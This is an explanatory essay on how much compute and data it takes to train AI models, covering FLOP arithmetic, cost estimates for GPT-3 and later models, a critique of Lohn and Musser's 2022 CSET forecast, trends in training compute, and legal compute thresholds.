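# The computing power and data needed to train AI systems, and who can get them

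## What does it take to train a machine learning system?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer fits a program to examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. This fitting is called training, and it takes computing power and data. A student can train a small system on a laptop. For the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, a single training run can occupy a data centre full of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few organisations can pay for one. A short calculation gives the size of a run. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI published the numbers needed for the calculation.

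Nearly all leading systems are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers that represent, for example, a picture or a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The parameters start out random. In training, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, moves each one a little in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. The finished product is mainly a very large file of numbers.

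Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers. The network then learns to predict the next token at every position. The correct token is already in the document, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use enormous quantities of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

Training takes a great deal of simple arithmetic. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Such chips are called accelerators. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU.

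### Operations and speeds

Researchers measure the work of training a model in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. "Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Writers often confuse FLOP and FLOP/s because "flops" has been used for both.

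A second mistake is to mix two ways of counting operations, which makes the result wrong by a factor of two. A multiplication followed by an addition is often a single instruction on the chip, and some authors count it as one operation. Chip makers count it as two when they advertise speeds. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of AI models, also counts it as two, as its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains.

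Papers from around 2020 often use a bigger unit, the petaFLOP/s-day. It is the amount of computation a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP.

Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so comparing their computing power also requires a common unit. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's advertised speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP). Amazon's Trainium2 is equivalent to about two thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's GB200 to about two and a half. The measure leaves out a chip's memory and the links between chips, which often determine how fast a real run goes. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume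 that developers get less computation out of it than out of an H100.

### Where the 6 comes from

For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the computing power needed for training by counting the operations for a single token. In the forward pass, when the token is processed through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 FLOP per parameter.

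The backward pass starts from the error at the output and works back to the first layer. At each layer, the computer calculates how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and uses this to adjust the parameters. It also calculates how much the error would change if each of the layer's inputs changed slightly, and uses this to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter for each token to the forward pass's 2, for a total of 6. Adjusting the parameters takes very little computation by comparison, because it happens once per batch and a batch can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens.

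For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion training tokens, or 3.15×10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 3.14×10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, because it uses the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with others in the same text. Attention takes more computation as the context, the text that the model handles at once, gets longer. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, it increases the computation in the forward pass by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the width of the network's layers. Brown and colleagues ignored attention because it typically made up less than 10% of the total computation for the models they were comparing. When developers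 train on very long contexts, the fraction is no longer small, and the rule can badly underestimate the computation required.

Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. Parts of the network are divided into many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token skips require no arithmetic, so the formula should include only the active ones. If GPT-3 had used only a tenth of its 175 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would have been 3.15×10^22 FLOP, and a calculation using the full parameter count would have overstated it tenfold. The chips' memory would still have had to hold all 175 billion. Brown and colleagues made a similar adjustment for T5, an older model in two halves. Each token passes through only one half, so they counted 3 FLOP per parameter per token.

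### Pretraining and what comes after it

GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were used for what developers now call pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers of modern systems train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good responses, using the same arithmetic as pretraining but usually far fewer tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu find that final runs took less than half of research spending on compute at each of the three companies they examined.

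*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates the computation needed for a common reinforcement learning method in which the model produces several answers to each prompt. Generating an answer takes a forward pass, which uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes the usual 6. Running the answers through a reference copy of the model, a common way to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one, adds another 2. The total is 8 FLOP per parameter for each token generated, or 10 with the reference copy.

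Reinforcement learning therefore takes only slightly more FLOP than pretraining, but the gap in chip time is wider. A document used in pretraining already exists, so the network can process all of its tokens together. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its answers one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes this sequential process in its formulas for computational requirements. The chips spend much of the generation time fetching parameters from memory.

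Running a finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it requires only the forward pass. For GPT-3 that takes 350 billion FLOP per token, or about a third of a millisecond on an H100 at full speed. The entire training run used as much compute as inference on 900 billion tokens. A hundred million people using a thousand tokens a day each would reach that total in nine days, so serving users of a popular product can soon take more compute than the final training run.

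### From operations to chips, days and dollars

Converting FLOP into chip-hours requires the chip's speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed that training achieves in practice. Utilisation is always well short of 100% because data arrive from memory more slowly than the chip can process them, results have to travel between chips, and some of the work cannot be divided evenly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. GPT-3's training run achieved about 25%, according to figures Epoch AI collected, and a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximise utilisation reached 43–52%.

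An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 teraFLOP/s. At that speed, a training run of 3.15×10^23 floating-point operations takes about 221,000 chip-hours, or nine days on 1,024 chips.

Rental prices are public, but they vary by measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals was $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

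| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Days on 1,024 H100s | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 295,000 | 12.0 | $808,000 | $1,041,000 |
| 40% | 221,000 | 9.0 | $606,000 | $781,000 |
| 50% | 177,000 | 7.2 | $485,000 | $625,000 |

So a repeat of GPT-3's training would cost somewhere between half a million and a million dollars. That covers one run that works the first time, and excludes experiments, staff and data. Chip prices affect the cost as much as engineering skill does. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which adds about $144,000 to the cost of a run at 40% utilisation. Older chips need far more hours. On Nvidia's V100, with a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, the same 3.15×10^23 FLOP would take 2.8 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. Researchers compare runs in FLOP because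 the amount of computation in a chip-hour changes with every generation of hardware.

### Estimating what developers do not disclose

OpenAI did not publish the parameter and token counts of GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, and the other leading developers have mostly kept theirs private too, so outsiders have to estimate training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, with introducing the two basic methods in 2018. The paper's dataset contains training compute estimates for 123 systems.

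When a model's parameter count and number of training tokens are public, the rule of 6 gives an estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Epoch gives every entry in its database a 90% confidence range. An entry marked "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

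Failing that, one can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed and an assumed utilisation. OpenAI said that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its picture-generating model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. At 125 teraFLOP/s and 30% utilisation, that makes 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Guessing the utilisation adds little error because the plausible range is narrow, but missing facts about the hardware add more. MedBERT, a medical language model, was reported to have trained for a week on one V100, but the number format was not given. Epoch AI estimates that this gap alone could change the answer fourfold.

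GPT-4's training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP depends on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. In its guide, Epoch uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, the class with an error factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that range would run from twice GPT-3's compute to two thousand times it. Epoch gives the same estimate a milder label, "low-precision", in its separate list of the largest models, and few people who quote the number mention either label.

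Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its cost when they don't know which chips were used or for how long. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP. Researchers can also use data-centre power to estimate a company's total stock of chips. From OpenAI's disclosures about its power, Epoch AI estimated that the company had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. These totals limit what a developer could have trained, but they don't show the size of any one training run, because the same chips also serve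 users and run experiments.

When a model's training hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores. For each of several standard tests, Epoch fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median across tests as its estimate. When Epoch checked the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10^24. Overestimates are to be expected when a developer has found a more efficient way to train, since better methods raise scores just as more compute does. Epoch does not use this approach for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute at inference. Most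 leading models now work that way, so the method doesn't cover many of the models whose training compute people most want to know.

Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to mid-2025, that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It labels nine of them "high-precision", none of which come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Errors in the estimates have little effect on the growth trend over a decade, because the totals have risen by many factors of ten and being wrong by a factor of three barely changes the trend. But such errors can make it hard to tell which of two rival models took more compute to train, or whether a particular model crossed a legal threshold.

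## What did Lohn and Musser argue in 2022?

The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing for a decade when Lohn and Musser (2022), researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*. They concluded that the growth could last a few more years at most and might already be slowing.

Lohn and Musser argued that compute for the largest training run could not go on doubling every 3.4 months, because money, chips and engineering would all fall short. They concluded that progress in AI would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on ever more compute. The second claim does not follow from the first, since compute growth at half the old pace would still be very fast.

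### The 3.4-month trendline

The figure of 3.4 months comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post with the same title as the CSET report. OpenAI estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. The systems range from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind presented in 2017. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true values. Its two methods gave similar results for AlexNet, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days.

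From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, training compute rose 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings in a little over five years. If it had followed Moore's law, the observation that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years, it would have risen sevenfold. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had roughly kept to Moore's law before 2012. OpenAI's post first gave the doubling time since 2012 as 3.5 months, and early responses use that figure, as does AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

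The rise came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and paying for them. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, because the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how quickly that room would disappear. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments, and calculated that the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would reach $200 billion in five to six years. That was about 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. A company that could spend $20 billion could keep up for about four years. Hardware a thousand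 times cheaper than expected would add only three or four years. Lohn and Musser make the same kind of argument about money, using later prices, and also consider chips and engineering.

### Had the trend already ended?

Lohn and Musser write that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. This is the weakest step in their report, and their own figures count against it. They put GPT-3's training compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's. AlphaGo Zero had already reached 300,000 times in October 2017, so the record doubled only once in the two and a half years to May 2020, while the trendline required nine doublings.

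Lyzhov (2021) had made this point a year earlier in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, which counted less than one doubling in training compute between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the three years before. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

The evidence was so thin that the estimate for a single model could change the trend. In the comments on Lyzhov's post, a reader pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4×10^24 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which would have left the trend roughly intact. Lyzhov had estimated 2×10^23 because he read DeepMind's description of the training differently. Another reader then found that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards. Correcting this reduced his estimate to 6×10^22,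 a fortieth of the figure the first reader had cited.

Lohn and Musser concede that GPT-3 fell below the fitted line. It used 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days where the line predicted 20,000, which put it about eight months behind. This is compatible with the stall Lyzhov described, though it sounds much milder. The record had hardly moved since AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero had been so far above the line that GPT-3 was only a little below it. Extending the line back from 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days in May 2020 gives about 35 for October 2017, and Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's total as 1,860.

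A month after the CSET report, Sevilla and colleagues published their larger dataset. They found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months during the period OpenAI had studied, which supports OpenAI's estimate for those years. From 2012 to 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months, and 9.9 months for the very large models that companies began to train in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement between OpenAI and Lyzhov to small samples and to fitting one trend line to two groups of models.

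The narrow claim that the trend cannot continue still holds if the trend has already broken, a possibility Lohn and Musser allow for. But the dates that follow show how long the old trend could have lasted, not what the largest run would cost.

### What staying on the line would cost

To put a price on compute, Lohn and Musser used Google's cloud service. At its advertised peak speed, a TPU v3 needed about 57 hours to do one petaFLOP/s-day of work, and renting it for that long cost about $450. GPT-3 would then have cost $1.65 million. By the end of 2021 the line had reached just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. From there the cost doubles every 3.4 months:

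| Cost of the largest run | Date on the trendline |
|---|---|
| $3.5 billion (the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory) | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion (finding the Higgs boson) | May 2023 |
| $450 billion (a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to the 2021 economy) | October 2024 |
| US GDP | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser thought a single model was unlikely to cost even as much as the search for the Higgs boson in the near term, and concluded that the growth trend in training compute would break within two to three years at the latest.

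The table assumes that compute never gets cheaper, and there was some evidence for that. Cloud prices for GPUs had hardly moved for years, and Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, gave only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100 from 2017. But this comparison uses 32-bit numbers, and developers mostly train with 16-bit numbers. At the rental prices used in that comparison, the A100 gives about twice as many 16-bit operations per dollar, because its peak speed is 312 teraFLOP/s and the V100's is 125. Lohn and Musser knew that lower precision had made training two to three times faster, but they expected little further speedup from it.

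Lohn and Musser then accounted for falling prices. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the largest training run would cost as much as US GDP in November 2026, five months later than if prices stayed constant. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. If it doubled every year, the date would still fall before the end of the decade.

These delays are short because the trendline is so steep. Suppose that the true cost of compute is lower than the estimate by a factor of *k*. The line then reaches any given cost later by

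delay in months = 3.4 × log₂ *k*

An error of a factor of two moves the date by 3.4 months, a factor of ten by 11 months, and a factor of a thousand by less than three years. Steadily falling prices instead slow the growth in cost. If compute per dollar doubles every 48 months, the cost of the largest run doubles every 1 / (1/3.4 − 1/48) = 3.7 months. If compute per dollar doubles every 24 months, the cost doubles every 4.0 months.

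For the same reason, Lohn and Musser's acknowledged simplifications matter little. They assumed 100% utilisation, so real costs would be two to three times higher. They thought $4.6 million was a better estimate for GPT-3 than their own $1.65 million, but kept the lower prices to avoid exaggerating the problem. They left out the compute needed to prepare data and to serve users. Their use of rental prices, however, could have made their estimates too high. They argued that cloud companies have narrow margins, while Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of what it charged the public. If Carey was right, the trend could continue for 11 more months.

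The calculation withstands almost any error about prices, but a moderate slowdown in growth would delay the crisis by many years. If compute doubled every six months instead of every 3.4, from the same starting point, the largest run would cost as much as US GDP around the end of 2029. Cheaper compute would also make much more difference at that slower pace. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move to 2032. With compute doubling every ten months, the date would be 2035 at constant prices and about 2045 with the same fall in prices.

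### How many chips it would take

Lohn and Musser also estimated the supply of chips, since it limits training however much money is available. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia's share was 15.23%, a rate of about 75 million a year. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37% of its GPUs, about 28 million a year, went there. Nvidia had about 80% of the market for data-centre accelerators, which puts the total across all manufacturers at about 35 million a year.

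If an accelerator lasts three years, about 105 million are in service at any time. Lohn and Musser assumed each runs at 163 teraFLOP/s, so together they would do about 1.9×10^10 petaFLOP/s-days of work in three years. The trendline reaches that amount in December 2025. A single model finished then would have used every accelerator in every data centre since the end of 2022.

The supply figure is rough, and nearly all the errors Lohn and Musser point out make it too high. Data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips, so 37% of Nvidia's revenue represents much less than 37% of its units. Many of the accelerators were suited only to inference. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) measured the 163 teraFLOP/s in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* on A100s, then Nvidia's best chip, and most chips in data centres were slower. Again, this hardly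 matters, because with ten times as many accelerators the date moves only to December 2026. Growth in production, which the calculation leaves out by holding shipments at 35 million a year, would also make little difference.

Lohn and Musser also warned that compute might become more expensive as demand outran supply. In 2021, buyers were paying two to three times the retail price for GPUs.

### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

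The last obstacle Lohn and Musser describe is the engineering problem of splitting a model across many chips. In earlier years, each chip held a full copy of the model and worked on its own share of the data. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers place different layers on different chips and often split single layers as well. The chips then have to pass results to one another constantly, and they sit idle while they wait. Lohn and Musser say that managing this communication is arguably the main impediment to larger models.

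Lohn and Musser's example is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021. One copy took up 280 GPUs in 35 servers. Each server held different layers, and its eight GPUs shared the work of each of those layers. Lohn and Musser write that the model used 4,480 GPUs and that eight copies ran at once, but eight copies need only 2,240. According to the developers' paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), 4,480 was the total number of GPUs in Nvidia's supercomputer, which had 560 servers with eight GPUs each.

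The paper also shows how much the waiting slows each GPU. Each ran at 126 teraFLOP/s with 280 servers, 121 with 350, and 113 with 420. Going from 280 to 420 servers, a 50% increase, made training about 35% faster. Some of this loss occurred because the test kept the batch at 1,920 examples, so each copy had less to do between exchanges as the number of copies grew.

A loss of that size is inconvenient but doesn't prevent training. Narayanan and colleagues had already run a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the rate Lohn and Musser adopted. Neither result shows what happens with 100,000 chips. Lohn and Musser refer to experts who doubted that developers could split models like GPT-3 much further. They give a calculation and a date for running out of money and chips but not for this limit, so this argument depends more on judgement than their other two.

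### A "GPT-4" with 17.5 trillion parameters

OpenAI had not yet released a successor to GPT-3, so Lohn and Musser imagined one a hundred times larger, with 17.5 trillion parameters, and called it GPT-4. They estimated its training compute with the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a formula fitted to smaller models that gives the least compute needed to train a model of a given size well. They found that training would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost more than $2 billion.

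By the rule of 6, 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days would put about 370 billion tokens through a model of 17.5 trillion parameters. This imagined GPT-4 is a hundred times larger than GPT-3 but learns from only a quarter more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. That follows from the law of Kaplan and colleagues, under which very large models trained on relatively little data make the best use of computing power. Researchers soon revised the law in favour of more data. In a follow-up, *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) put the cost of training a trillion-parameter model at about $25 million under the old law and $650 million under the new one. The 2022 estimate of GPT-4's total computing power held up better than the model size it implied. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 used about half as much computing power, while Lohn put its size in the hundreds of billions of parameters.

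These estimates also weaken the report's broad claim. Lohn and Musser say that 83,000 GPUs are 0.2% of a year's supply and that a nation-state could afford $2 billion. At the speed they assume, those GPUs would do about 4.9 million petaFLOP/s-days of work in a year, more than 1,300 times what it took to train GPT-3. By their own numbers, then, the largest training run could have grown more than a thousandfold before money or chips became an absolute limit. On the trendline, it would have grown that much by about August 2022, but slower growth could have continued for years.

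### Where progress would come from instead

Lohn and Musser doubted that better algorithms could fully make up for slower growth in compute. In 2018 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute it had needed in 2012. Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Efficiency had therefore doubled fewer than five times, while compute had doubled about 18 times. Efficiency had improved faster in some fields over short periods, but it would have had to speed up in every field, for years, to replace the growth in compute.

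Lohn and Musser saw more promise in work that needs less compute from the start. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was changing biochemistry, and training it had taken a few weeks on 16 TPUs, at a cost they estimated in the tens of thousands of dollars. The best image classifier of the time had been trained in two days on 512 TPUs. Mixture-of-experts models also saved compute, though Lohn and Musser thought they were less capable in any one area than the largest single models. They did not expect quantum computers or brain-like chips to help soon enough to matter.

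Developers could also spread the cost of a large model over many uses by training it once and fine-tuning it for each. OpenAI had adapted GPT-3 into Codex, which writes program code, and Lohn and Musser suggest that this shift towards fine-tuning might explain why GPT-4 had not yet appeared. Fine-tuning is an odd alternative to using more compute, however, because someone must first train a large model.

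AlphaFold shows that important results can come from little compute. OpenAI made the same point in 2018 with a list of influential papers that used little compute, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based. But such breakthroughs appeared throughout the years when compute grew fastest, so they don't indicate a change of direction. The comparison with AlexNet also suggests that compute contributed more to progress than efficiency did. If compute doubled every ten months, it would still grow faster than efficiency improved on AlexNet's task.

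Garfinkel had already argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's data could be read as a reason to expect very capable systems later rather than sooner. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, summarises his reasoning. If the progress of recent years required such enormous increases in compute, then a given increase produces less progress than people had thought, and compute could not keep growing at that rate. Lohn and Musser share the premise that compute had driven progress and that its growth would slow, from which one can infer that progress would slow too. Their more hopeful conclusion is that other methods would replace compute as the source of much of the progress. That needs evidence that those methods can do so, and a few examples provide little.

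### Advice to governments

Lohn and Musser end with three recommendations for American policymakers, and they put people first. If progress depends on better algorithms and on managing huge clusters, a country gains more from skilled researchers than from outspending its rivals on chips. They recommend more money for AI and computer science education, more H-1B visas (the US work permit for skilled foreigners) for AI researchers, and making the country more attractive to immigrants in general. *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* reports that a later CSET survey of more than 400 researchers supported this emphasis on people.

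They also wanted the government to train researchers as well as give them compute. A task force was then planning the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give American researchers computing power, data and tools. Lohn and Musser doubted that the scheme could ever match the large research centres in compute. They recommended that it provide compute where it could, especially to academics and students, and teach people to write more efficient algorithms and divide work across many chips. They hoped for joint projects with specialists in distributed systems and programming languages.

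Finally, they recommend that policymakers encourage the owners of the largest models to open them to vetted researchers who cannot train their own, while taking account of the risk of misuse. Otherwise, they argue, a few companies or governments would control the models that everyone else's research depends on. They admit they have no firm rule for when a model is too dangerous to share.

The advice on talent is strongest if the broad claim is right and algorithms matter more than compute. The case for access does not depend on that claim, because if compute kept growing, the largest models would cost more to train, fewer organisations could afford to train one, and access would become more urgent.

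## How much have training runs grown, and did the 2022 forecast hold?

Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, compared with nearly twelvefold on the 2022 trendline, which doubles every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser were right that the old pace could not last. Still, the largest known training run grew roughly 1,600-fold, from GPT-3's 3.1×10^23 FLOP in May 2020 to about 5×10^26 in July 2025.

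### Why the measurements differ

Most estimates made since OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months put the doubling time for training compute between five and seven months. Sevilla and colleagues got 5.6 months from 98 models released between 2010 and 2022. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. Its *Trends in AI* page, last updated in November 2026, gives 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020.

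| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | "Large-scale" models only | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
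| Epoch AI | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The 9.9-month figure is the least secure. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the "large-scale" models by eye and then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They fitted the trend to only 16 models and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Epoch AI later adopted a simpler rule, which counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute at release, and this rule gives much faster growth.

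AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero took far more compute than other systems of the time, mostly to simulate the Go games they trained on. They made OpenAI's trend line steeper because its series ended shortly after them. Lyzhov's comparison started from them, so growth seemed to stall in the following years. Epoch AI prefers to leave both systems out, which raises its estimate of growth since 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year.

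But growth did run faster before 2018, since the larger sample of Sevilla and colleagues also shows a doubling time of under four months for OpenAI's period. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, but that runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. If so, OpenAI measured a one-off period of catching up, and Lohn and Musser extrapolated from it.

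Language models caught up in a similar way a little later. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, because they started far below the largest game-playing systems. They matched those systems around the time of GPT-3, and the training compute of the leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3, for the period to May 2024).

### The largest runs

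OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, citing leaked data that SemiAnalysis examined, that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, those chips could do 6.4×10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP therefore implies that the chips averaged about a third of their peak speed, which is plausible. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed in December 2023. Its training took about 5×10^25 FLOP, an estimate based on test scores and what is known about the hardware.

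Evidence from Epoch AI points to two quite different totals for the computing power used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's list of the largest models gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP, inferred from test scores. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, that would be between 1.2×10^26 and 5.6×10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the first total. The hardware-based estimate probably deserves more weight, because test scores are an indirect guide to computing power and GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size.

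The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. Epoch AI calls its estimate of 4.6×10^26 "high-precision" because xAI and Musk had discussed the hardware and training time. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5×10^26. Some people have put an xAI run as high as 10^27, which Transformer considers dubious. Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

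The figures for 2026 models are much weaker. In autumn 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. But the hardware for one already existed. *Today's largest data center* (Lee, 2025) calculates the monthly capacity of a single site at the end of that year. Over three months, that capacity comes to about 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

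An estimate posted on a forum gives the same number for the largest 2026 models, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the most likely example. It assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. The estimate is an informed guess about what a company could have done with its chips, and is not based on any disclosure about Mythos 5.

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters estimate the chance of a 10^27 run before June 2027. The organisers will judge the outcome by developers' statements or, if there are none, by Epoch AI's estimates, so an undisclosed run might never count.

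### How many models are above the legal thresholds

These estimates matter legally because lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", and the US government chose 10^26 FLOP for its AI Diffusion Framework's rules on "controlled models".

Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 through mid-2025, and listed 22 more that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26, but the plausible range starts at 5×10^25, so it may be below 10^26. GPT-4.5 would also exceed 10^26 if the hardware figures are right. Between one and three models had therefore passed 10^26 by mid-2025, not counting Grok 4, which came out too late for the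 list.

Developers rarely settle such doubts. Anthropic did so once, when it told Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's account on his blog.

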